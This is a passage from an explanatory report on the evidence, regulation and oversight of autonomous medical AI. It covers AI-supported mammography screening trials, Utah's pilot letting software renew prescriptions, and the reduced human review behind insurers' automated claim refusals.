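A person still decided every result, but nobody checked the software's choice of how many people would read each woman's images, so the system was already autonomous in that narrow respect. As a precaution, the investigators allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone. When the software failed, as it did for 342 women, the images went to ordinary reading. The investigators also planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women had joined. It set a minimum of three cancers found per 1,000 women in the AI group, and the actual figure was 6.1.

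*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the full screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) adds the interval cancer results after two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
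|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading, and the trial's main purpose was to test whether interval cancers would rise as a result. The investigators weighed interval cancers against reading workload and set the non-inferiority margin at 20%. They were therefore prepared to accept up to a fifth more interval cancers, or about 19 on top of the 93 in the double-reading group.

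The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end was just within the allowed margin, so the method passed.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial did not establish this, because the confidence interval includes both no change and a modest increase. The evidence that AI-supported reading found more cancers at screening is much firmer, but that gain is hard to interpret. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Leaving chance aside, the other 65 are cancers that would have been found later or would never have harmed the woman. Detecting either kind raises the measured sensitivity, but finding a harmless cancer, which is called overdiagnosis, exposes a woman to treatment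 she did not need.

Hernström and colleagues give some grounds for optimism about the additional cancers. Most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had more in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, but no more of the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless.

The trial tested the arrangement as a whole, so its results can't separate the effect of removing a reader from the effect of giving the remaining reader risk scores and marks. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, listed other limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience.

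### Two readers who look for less time

In Germany's PRAIM study, two readers still examined every woman's images, with the option of using Vara's software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal and classified another 1.5% as highly suspicious. Only after a radiologist had called a highly suspicious examination normal did the software show the suspicious area and prompt the radiologist to reconsider.

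After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate. PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some used it for images tagged normal and then switched back to their old viewer for the rest, so Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis with one that corrected for this. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer for which overdiagnosis is a particular worry. Stefan Bunk, one of the paper's lead authors, co-founded Vara.

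The study is more informative about how radiologists read when software sorts the images first. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on untagged ones. Normal images may be quicker to read anyway, so the tag may not explain the whole difference. Still, the German programme could meet its rule that two people read every mammogram even if both looked at most of them very briefly.

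### Software as the second reader

In MASAI and PRAIM the software advised radiologists. Google's system has also been evaluated in Britain as a second reader, with its own vote on whether to recall a woman. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it on past mammograms from 115,973 women in the National Health Service (NHS). The software flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer, while the first human reader had flagged 43.7%. Both percentages look low because the study counted every cancer diagnosed over the next 39 months, including those found only at the following screening. Specificity was 94.3% for the software and 95.2% for the reader.

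In Britain, when two readers disagree, other readers arbitrate and make the final decision, so a dissenting vote matters only if the arbitrators uphold it. Some centres also arbitrate cases where both readers want a recall. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's system for 45,602 women from two London centres. They then asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate. Final sensitivity was 49.2% with the software and 48.0% with two human readers. Specificity was 96.8% with the software and 96.5% without it. Both results met a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points. Reading time fell by an estimated 40%, although arbitrations rose by about half.

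Arbitration removed most of the software's advantage in finding cancers early. Among women who later had an interval cancer, the software or the first reader had flagged 32.4%, but arbitration left only 8.8% due for recall. With two human readers, the share fell from 15.4% to 5.9%. In total, arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the software.

The arbitrators had reasons to be sceptical of the software. Arbitration in the AI group also spared nearly 3,900 women without cancer a recall that one of the first two readers had recommended. Among 84 of the overruled cases for which the tumour's location was known, the software had marked the wrong place in 36. A radiologist who sees healthy tissue inside the marked area has little reason to recall the woman, even if she has a tumour somewhere else. Giving radiologists better marks and explanations would probably help more here than letting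 the software make the final decision.

A programme can also set up the software to save work without adding disputes. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 arrangements using data from 10,889 women in the Grampian region of Scotland. In one simulation, the software replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first that the images were normal. This would have cut reading by 37% and still found every cancer that ordinary double reading found.

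The Grampian team also tried the reverse in live screening. When two people had decided against a recall but the software recommended one, radiologists took another look. They reviewed 1,345 examinations this way, most in 30 seconds or less, and found 11 more cancers. If the two arrangements were combined, radiologists would use some of the time saved on clear cases to recheck doubtful ones.

### No radiologist for low-risk images

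In all these arrangements, at least one person looks at every image. In Spain, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran a trial called AITIC to test an arrangement in which no one looks at some of the images. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the results for 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. The investigators applied both ordinary double reading and an AI-based strategy to each woman's images. Under the AI-based strategy, images that Transpara classified as low-risk counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

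The second strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but it also raised recalls by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%) and therefore failed its non-inferiority test for recalls. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5%, but wrongly reports that the strategy passed.

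This failure is weak evidence against letting software clear images alone. A woman whose images the software cleared could not be recalled under the AI strategy, so clearing images could only lower the number of recalls. The whole increase came from the part of the arrangement that kept people in charge, in which two radiologists read the images with AI support.

For every 1,000 women, the strategy added about seven recalls and found one more cancer. Ordinary double reading had needed between seven and eight recalls for each cancer, so the added recalls found cancers at about the same rate. A programme might reasonably accept that exchange, but it would have to do so openly, because the strategy did not meet the study's preset limit on recalls. It would also need enough staff to do further tests on about 15% more women, which would use up some of the time saved on reading.

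The results also depended on the type of image. With ordinary digital mammograms, both detection and recalls rose. Tomosynthesis builds a layered picture of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. With it, detection and recalls stayed about the same while the workload still fell by 65.5%, so reducing the workload does not have to increase recalls.

For autonomy, the number of cancers the software cleared by mistake matters more. As with AutoPap, a higher overall detection rate can hide these. AITIC's main outcomes were workload, cancers found and recalls, and none of these includes cancers that surface after both strategies gave a normal result. Radiologists in the trial also read the cleared images as part of ordinary double reading, a safeguard that an autonomous programme would not have.

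PRAIM gives a more direct estimate of what human readers add. In the group screened with AI support, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal, and radiologists read them anyway. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Among the other women in the group, radiologists found one cancer for about every six recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, and recalls 15% lower.

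On these figures, a programme that stopped reading such images would miss about one in 80 of the cancers it now finds at screening and avoid about a sixth of its recalls. The true loss could be larger, because automation bias may have led some readers to trust the tag and miss a cancer. In the comparison group, where radiologists could not see the tags, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had classed as normal, or about one in 4,300, compared with about one in 7,700 when at least one reader used the software. These numbers are small, and the groups were not randomised. PRAIM also had no data yet on interval cancers.

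The evidence is good enough to justify a randomised trial in which both groups have AI support and only one has people reading the low-risk images. Neither MASAI nor AITIC made that comparison.

### Vara's certificate

A medical device sold in the European Union needs a CE mark, which indicates that it meets EU safety and performance requirements. For higher-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body must first assess the evidence. In October 2025, Vara's software received a certificate to act as an independent second reader. On 2 September 2026, Business Wire's *Vara Receives World-First CE Certification for Autonomous AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) announced another certificate, for "autonomous triage". It allows the software to report clearly normal examinations without a radiologist, while at least one radiologist reads every other examination. The certificate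 covers only organised screening, so a doctor still reads the images of women with symptoms.

Vara named PRAIM as an important part of its evidence. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* objected that PRAIM had tested AI-supported double reading, a different arrangement from the one now certified. That is true of the study's main result. The calculation about leaving images unread is relevant to autonomous triage, but it was made retrospectively, using images that people had read. Vara has not said which notified body assessed the software.

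The company gives much of the credit for the certificate to a monitoring system called ATMON. The system sets the threshold at which the software clears images at each site, then tracks changes in X-ray equipment, the health of the software, daily performance, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. If any of these moves outside set limits, ATMON returns the whole site to full reading by radiologists. This is a form of escalation, but it depends on the site's overall performance rather than on a single woman's images.

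A test of Google's system in London shows what can go wrong without such monitoring. Kelly and colleagues ran it at 12 sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting its results affect anyone's care. In the first weeks, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had set the software's thresholds using images from around 2016, and the services had since bought newer X-ray machines. After the team reset the thresholds, the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

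A site can easily notice a jump in recalls within weeks, but an increase in missed cancers among the cleared images would be much harder to detect, because nobody looks at those images. If a site screens 20,000 women a year and the software clears 57% of them, then at the rate in PRAIM's AI group, the cleared images would contain one or two cancers a year that a radiologist would have found. If that number doubled to three, nobody could distinguish the increase from chance, and the missed cancers might not be found for another year or two. Sudden changes in the software's scores would give an earlier warning. A programme could also have radiologists read a random sample of cleared images, and would learn more by pooling results from many sites.

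The return to full human reading also depends on having enough radiologists. If the software clears 57% of examinations and two people read the rest, a site that goes back to full reading immediately more than doubles its radiologists' work. A programme that adopted the software because it was short of staff might have nobody to do the extra reading. It would need an agreement with other sites to take the extra images, or have to accept delays.

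Vara presents ATMON as the continuous human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require of high-risk systems. The Next Web reports that this requirement will apply to medical devices from August 2028. ATMON is software, so whether it amounts to human oversight will depend on who sets its limits, who sees its warnings and whether a radiologist can stop the system without waiting for a warning.

### Who can drop the second reader

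A CE mark allows Vara to sell its software for autonomous triage. It does not oblige any screening programme to use the software, and it does not change a programme's rule about how many people must read a mammogram. Vara accepts that some national guidelines do not yet permit autonomous triage and that programmes will not adopt it straight away.

Sweden's 21 regions, which run and pay for health care, largely decide how many readers examine each mammogram. Many had already begun introducing AI-supported screening when MASAI's final results came out in January 2026, according to Lund University. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, called the bar for starting "rather low", since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. MASAI's results support using one reader for most women, but they provide no evidence about using none. The region around Copenhagen in Denmark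 also uses AI routinely, and de Vries and colleagues report that its reading workload has fallen by a third.

Germany has a binding national rule that two people must read each examination. The Federal Joint Committee, which includes representatives of doctors, hospitals and health insurers, issues the directive that governs cancer screening under public health insurance. Eisemann and colleagues wrote in 2025 that two radiologists in the programme read each examination independently, and that a consensus conference with a head radiologist follows if either finds it suspicious. They called for guidelines on when AI-supported reading could replace double reading by people, and for a review of the legal consequences. Vara says that more than half of Germany's organised screening already uses its software, but German sites cannot use the new certificate to leave images unread as long as the two-reader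 rule stands.

UK ministers decide screening policy on the advice of the UK National Screening Committee, an expert body. Kelly and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the NHS programme still required two human readers and would have to change its guidelines before software could replace one. It would also need new computer systems. At the time of their study, the national screening software could not automatically record an AI result, and eight of the nine screening services they interviewed used paper to show readers the next step.

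The government announced a much larger British trial, EDITH, in February 2025. *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* put the number of women at nearly 700,000, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the trial would test five AI systems at 30 sites from April. The start slipped, and the trial's entry in the public ISRCTN register, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), still listed it as not yet recruiting in late November 2025, with a target of 660,000 women.

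Healthcare Management's *AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* reported that each mammogram now needs two specialists and that the AI being tested in EDITH would allow one to do the work. British women are invited for screening every three years, while most women in Sweden are invited every 18 months to two years. A full count of interval cancers would therefore have to wait until at least three years after the last woman in the trial had her mammogram.

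## Repeat prescriptions in Utah: waiving the rule that a clinician must prescribe

AutoPap, IDx-DR and Vara's software can each report a normal result without a clinician, but none can order treatment. In the United States, prescribing requires a professional licence. In January 2026 Utah began letting the company Doctronic use software to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician had already written. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the programme as the first state-approved one in the country to give AI a legal part in such decisions.

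### How the state waived the rule

The Utah Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it a regulatory sandbox to run. The Office can waive a rule only if the agency that enforces it also signs. For prescriptions, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, all three parties signed it in October 2025. The Division promised not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic for 12 months, as long as the company followed the agreed procedure. The agreement did not license the software or change the law. All other state and federal law still applied, and the Office could end the arrangement at any time.

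Doctronic proposed starting with renewals because they are frequent and often routine. Doctors commonly approve them without speaking to the patient, or after a standard set of questions. All but five of Utah's counties have areas short of primary care doctors, so a patient whose prescription has run out may wait a long time for an appointment.

The evidence before launch was much thinner than for IDx-DR. Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations in which its software's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care differs from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months. The state intended the pilot to supply the missing evidence.

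### From the request to the pharmacy

Suppose a patient has taken the same blood pressure tablet, lisinopril, for two years. Lisinopril is on Doctronic's list. The patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside verification service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. If it can't, the request stops. Otherwise, the software searches Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If a doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

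Next, the patient answers questions about what the tablet is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects, and about other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor. It should escalate if the information conflicts, the history is complicated or there are signs of a drug-related problem. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor.

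The software relies heavily on what patients report. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that it can't take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, while a pharmacist can. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so a patient may sincerely report that the tablet is working when it isn't. The list also includes two dementia drugs, and patients who take them may have trouble giving an accurate history.

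The doctor who first prescribed the tablet may never hear about the renewal. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that patients are responsible for telling their doctors, although the company sends its renewals to Surescripts.

Medical Economics (2026) reported that patients paid $4 per renewal, which the company said covered identity checks and retrieving medical records. The agreement had promised patients free identity checks. Patients whose requests the software did not clear could have a free video visit with a doctor. This benefits patients, but it means the company may have to pay for a doctor's time when a request is escalated. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* nevertheless says that companies gain nothing by escalating less.

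### What the software may not renew

Doctronic's software may not start a new prescription or change a dose. The list of about 190 drugs leaves out controlled substances, such as opioids, as well as injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

Despite the exclusion for laboratory monitoring, the list includes metformin for diabetes, several statins for cholesterol and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. Doctors use kidney tests to check that metformin is still safe and thyroid tests to set the dose of levothyroxine. The software is supposed to ask whether the patient has had the appropriate tests, which is a weaker check than seeing the results.

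### What the first 250 counts

The agreement set out three phases, with less checking by doctors in each:

| Phase | What doctors review | How long it lasts under the signed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| 2 | Every renewal, after the software has issued it | Next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | A monthly sample of 5 to 10% of renewals | Rest of the pilot |

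Phase 1 keeps a human in the loop, and from phase 2 the system is autonomous.

Accounts of the pilot differ on what the figure of 250 refers to. In the signed agreement, it is a number of patients, whatever drugs they take. Medical Economics reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and the Office later changed the contract to adopt a similar rule. According to the Office's published answers, each group of medicines now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval.

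The new rule is much safer. Under the old one, blood thinners could have moved to phase 2 after doctors had checked only a handful of blood thinner renewals, because most of the renewals they checked could have been for drugs such as antacids or allergy tablets. But 250 renewals is still a small sample for detecting rare harm. If doctors found no dangerous errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

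### The first five months

The published results for the first five months all come from phase 1. The software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. Reasons for escalation included complications and the need for new laboratory work, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor considered renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations.

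These figures show that a doctor would usually sign the software's recommendations. If the same pattern held in phase 2, then of every 1,000 renewals the software sent straight to a pharmacy, the first doctor would have wanted more information on 90, and neither doctor would have endorsed roughly 30.

Those 30 patients would not necessarily come to harm. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the state knew of no serious safety incidents. In its analyses, Doctronic had rated the disagreements between software and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave had found vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

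The 91% is hard to interpret because the reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, and their approvals help decide whether its product can move to the next phase. They also judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software had not asked about a new medicine, the doctor might have had no way to notice.

A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had not approved the renewal, so the second opinion could raise the 97% figure but never lower it. The AutoPap trial had a similar problem because it rechecked only disagreements.

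In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, the Office said that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. The best test of this would be double reading by independent doctors who had not seen the software's recommendation. The test would need to include cases the company's doctors had approved, and investigators would have to follow what happened to the patients. The Office told the board that an independent evaluation had begun.

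Doctronic's agreement required the company to measure how often doctors agreed with its software, but set no minimum rate. The state was stricter with Legion Health, a second company it authorised to renew some psychiatric drugs. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reported that doctors had to agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 renewals, and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

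Legion could have no more than four disagreements on the first test. At 91% agreement, Doctronic would have had about 22, though the comparison is rough because the companies renew different drugs. A numerical threshold gives a company's doctors a reason to approve doubtful cases, which makes outside review more important.

### The licensing board asks for a halt

The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The signatories argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without it patients could remain on outdated treatment for months or years.

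The directors of the Office and the Division refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They also called the board's role advisory and suggested that its members had bypassed the state's open meetings law by agreeing on the letter outside a public meeting.

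The directors were right about who had the power to decide. The legislature had given that power to the Office and the agency that regulates the profession, and the board was not a party to the agreement. Doctronic had promised to share its performance results with the board, but nobody needed the board's consent.

Their answer on safety was weaker. In phase 1 a doctor had to approve every renewal, which protected patients, but the board mainly worried about what would happen when that approval ended. Phase 1 was the easiest time to pause, because no patient yet depended on an autonomous service.

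The board's letter also described renewals as more careful than they often are. Every signatory was a doctor or physician assistant, so they knew the work well but belonged to the professions whose work the software might take over. The Office has a mandate to foster innovation as well as protect the public.

National medical organisations shared the board's concern. The AMA's John Whyte told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk and that medicine involves "judgment, context, and accountability". In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

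Supporters replied that the existing system also harms patients. Margaret Busse, who heads the Utah Department of Commerce, told Fortune that the state wanted to learn where AI could lower costs and improve access in low-risk care. A commentary in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) argued that the pilot was needed because so little real-world evidence existed.

The Office cited an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking medicines as prescribed. That figure is a poor guide to what faster renewals could achieve, because it also covers people who forget their tablets, can't afford them or stop because of side effects. The pilot would have to show how many patients go without medicine because they can't get a renewal in time, and whether Doctronic reaches them.

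The board had a larger role in pilots after the dispute. It formed an AI working group that meets regularly with the Office, which now presents new proposals to it. The Office also asked the board to help assess about 40 of them. The board can now object before a pilot starts, but it still has no veto.

### Medical records: the May memorandum

Critics also objected that Doctronic could renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed, but does not reliably include blood test results, blood pressure readings, a new pregnancy or a note that a doctor has stopped the drug. In a memorandum dated 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to make access to the full record a condition of the pilot.

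The Office began by asking how much information people have when they renew prescriptions. Doctors covering for colleagues often work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. In Utah, a pharmacist can supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The Office concluded that requiring the software to have full records would hold it to a standard that many human services don't meet.

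This is a fair reply to anyone who compares Doctronic with an ideal family doctor. But an emergency refill is meant to tide a patient over, while Doctronic can supply up to 90 days and then renew again. The pharmacist may also know the patient and can talk to them face to face. The Office conceded this, and accepted that missing information generally matters most in long-term treatment. Common practice also shows only what regulators tolerate, and some of it may itself be unsafe.

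The Office then set out three options and chose Option B. Option A would have allowed a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. Option B required Doctronic to recommend these steps on the first or second visit, and to record the reason if a patient declined. Option C would have left the pilot unchanged.

The main concern it raised about A was access. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and so might have no record to retrieve. But most of them could still have qualified by taking the free appointment, so A would have excluded far fewer than 22.1% of adults.

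The Office also argued that records would add little safety, partly because the riskiest drugs were already excluded and partly because doctors reviewed every renewal in phase 1. But that review ends in phase 2, when the records would be most useful. A better compromise would have been to use B while doctors reviewed every renewal and A afterward.

### Stricter terms for the riskier drugs

The Office proposed stricter conditions for several drugs that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had singled out. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and any other drugs of its type.

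For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the software would ask before every renewal about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures. A "yes" to any of these would send the case to a doctor. The first renewal would cover 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about 90 days and have a medical review twice a year after that. Doctronic would also need current laboratory results on file before releasing the drug.

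The Office proposed similar checks for long-term use of the steroid prednisone, with a visit at 60 days and then every three months. The software would never renew a short course of steroids by itself. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a visit at 90 days.

For these drugs, the Office was choosing something close to option A, because the patient could not decline and carry on. It also weakened its own argument that the list had already dealt with the drugs for which records matter most. These were proposals, and the Office's published answers confirm only some of the changes. Flecainide and butalbital (a sedative found in some headache tablets) are off the list.

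### Whose mistake is it?

The maker of IDx-DR had offered to accept liability for its software's errors. But Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. For a patient who paid only $4 a month for renewals, the limit would have been $200.

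The Office objected that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. In the May memorandum it proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and removing the other two terms for renewals. The Office now says in its published answers that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance covering AI or insure themselves.

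Doctronic says it has such a policy. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who sits on the Office's advisory group, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet worked out who is liable when medical AI causes harm.

Each renewal also carries a licensed doctor's name, which the Office presents as a guarantee that a practitioner is accountable for it. The Office also tells the public that licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". But in the agreement, the Division promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

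This is reasonable for a doctor who never saw the case, but the doctor named on the prescription then has less professional responsibility than patients would probably assume. Patients can still sue, so in practice their protection depends mostly on the company and its insurance.

### Federal law and other states

Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law, like state law, technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. This gives a company much less security than an authorisation would, because the agency could change its mind. It also means the FDA has not reviewed a trial of the software, although it did review trials of AutoPap and IDx-DR.

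In Congress, Representative David Schweikert has introduced the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would let AI systems prescribe. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains that the bill would apply only where state law also authorised the technology to prescribe the drug. A temporary waiver like Utah's might not count as such authorisation.

Arizona and Texas also have AI sandboxes, and Wyoming was preparing one when Utah announced its pilot. Doctronic has held talks about moving into Arizona and Wyoming. Other states have instead required human involvement in insurance refusals and psychotherapy.

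A bill in Iowa would create a board of autonomous medical practice, a permanent body that would license AI services. Utah's Office has presented the state's medical board with several long-term models, one of which is similar. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training, the state would monitor the system through a "digital residency", and the Division could take action against it afterwards. Under another model, AI would work with a doctor who oversees it. If an AI system were licensed, a regulator could suspend its licence when it performed badly.

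### From renewals to first prescriptions

In April 2026 the Office reassured the board that Doctronic's software could not start a new prescription. By October the Office had authorised software from another company, Nolla Health, to do so. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that the software could prescribe creams and other topical treatments to adults with acne that is not severe. It can choose only from treatments approved in advance.

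A doctor approves every prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. For pilots like this, the Office asks for at least 95% agreement with doctors and no cases where the software missed a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. The required agreement rate is lower than Legion's, although starting a treatment generally takes more judgement than continuing one. But a wrongly chosen acne cream is unlikely to do serious harm, and doctors can reasonably disagree about which one to try first.

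Unlike Doctronic, Nolla worked with the medical board before launching. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot still left federal questions open, including whether the software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The state had also approved a third company for renewals and another to design pelvic floor exercise programmes, though neither had started by early October. Mello had warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which approval of one use of AI quickly leads to a much larger role than first intended.

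Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026. It needed a new decision from the Office to continue, and the Office's published answers do not record one. The Office can extend a waiver for a limited time, but a permanent change would require legislation or a formal amendment to the licensing rules. By 30 November each year, the Office must report its findings to the legislature and recommend any changes to the law.

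## Insurance refusals and psychotherapy: US laws that require a licensed human

While Utah waived its rule that prescriptions must come from a clinician, other states passed laws that reserve decisions for licensed humans. A California law of 2024 bars software from refusing insurance cover on medical grounds, and an Illinois law of 2025 bars it from conducting psychotherapy.

### How an insurer refuses care

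American health insurers generally pay only for medically necessary care, which roughly means care that suits the patient's condition by accepted clinical standards. They check this through utilization review, which can happen before treatment (prior authorization), during it, or after the bill arrives. A reviewer compares the patient's diagnosis and the requested treatment with the insurer's written criteria.

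Former insurance executives told the news organisation ProPublica how insurers usually review a claim. Staff enter the claim, a nurse screens it, and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews it. Processing a refusal can cost the insurer a few hundred dollars. The patient can appeal, and an independent reviewer may eventually decide the case.

Many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refused it for medical reasons. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had found a way to get the doctor's signature with very little effort.

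### Cigna's 300,000 refusals

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PXDX system, which compared claims with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepts for particular illnesses and marked those that didn't match for refusal. Medical directors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

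Cigna's PXDX system made it profitable to refuse small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the system a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. It estimated it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. If a proper review had cost $200 per claim, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the refusals would have saved. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal.

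Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although the test had just found one. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. But a patient who has to pay $350 for one test may well decide not to have another.

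None of this required AI, and Cigna (2025) has since denied in court that PXDX is even an "algorithm". A doctor signed every refusal, so there was formally a human in the loop, but the doctor had seen nothing to base a medical judgement on.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The dispute over UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how much care a patient will need after a serious illness or injury. The tool compares the patient with about six million others in a database, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), an article by a prominent critic of the insurance industry.

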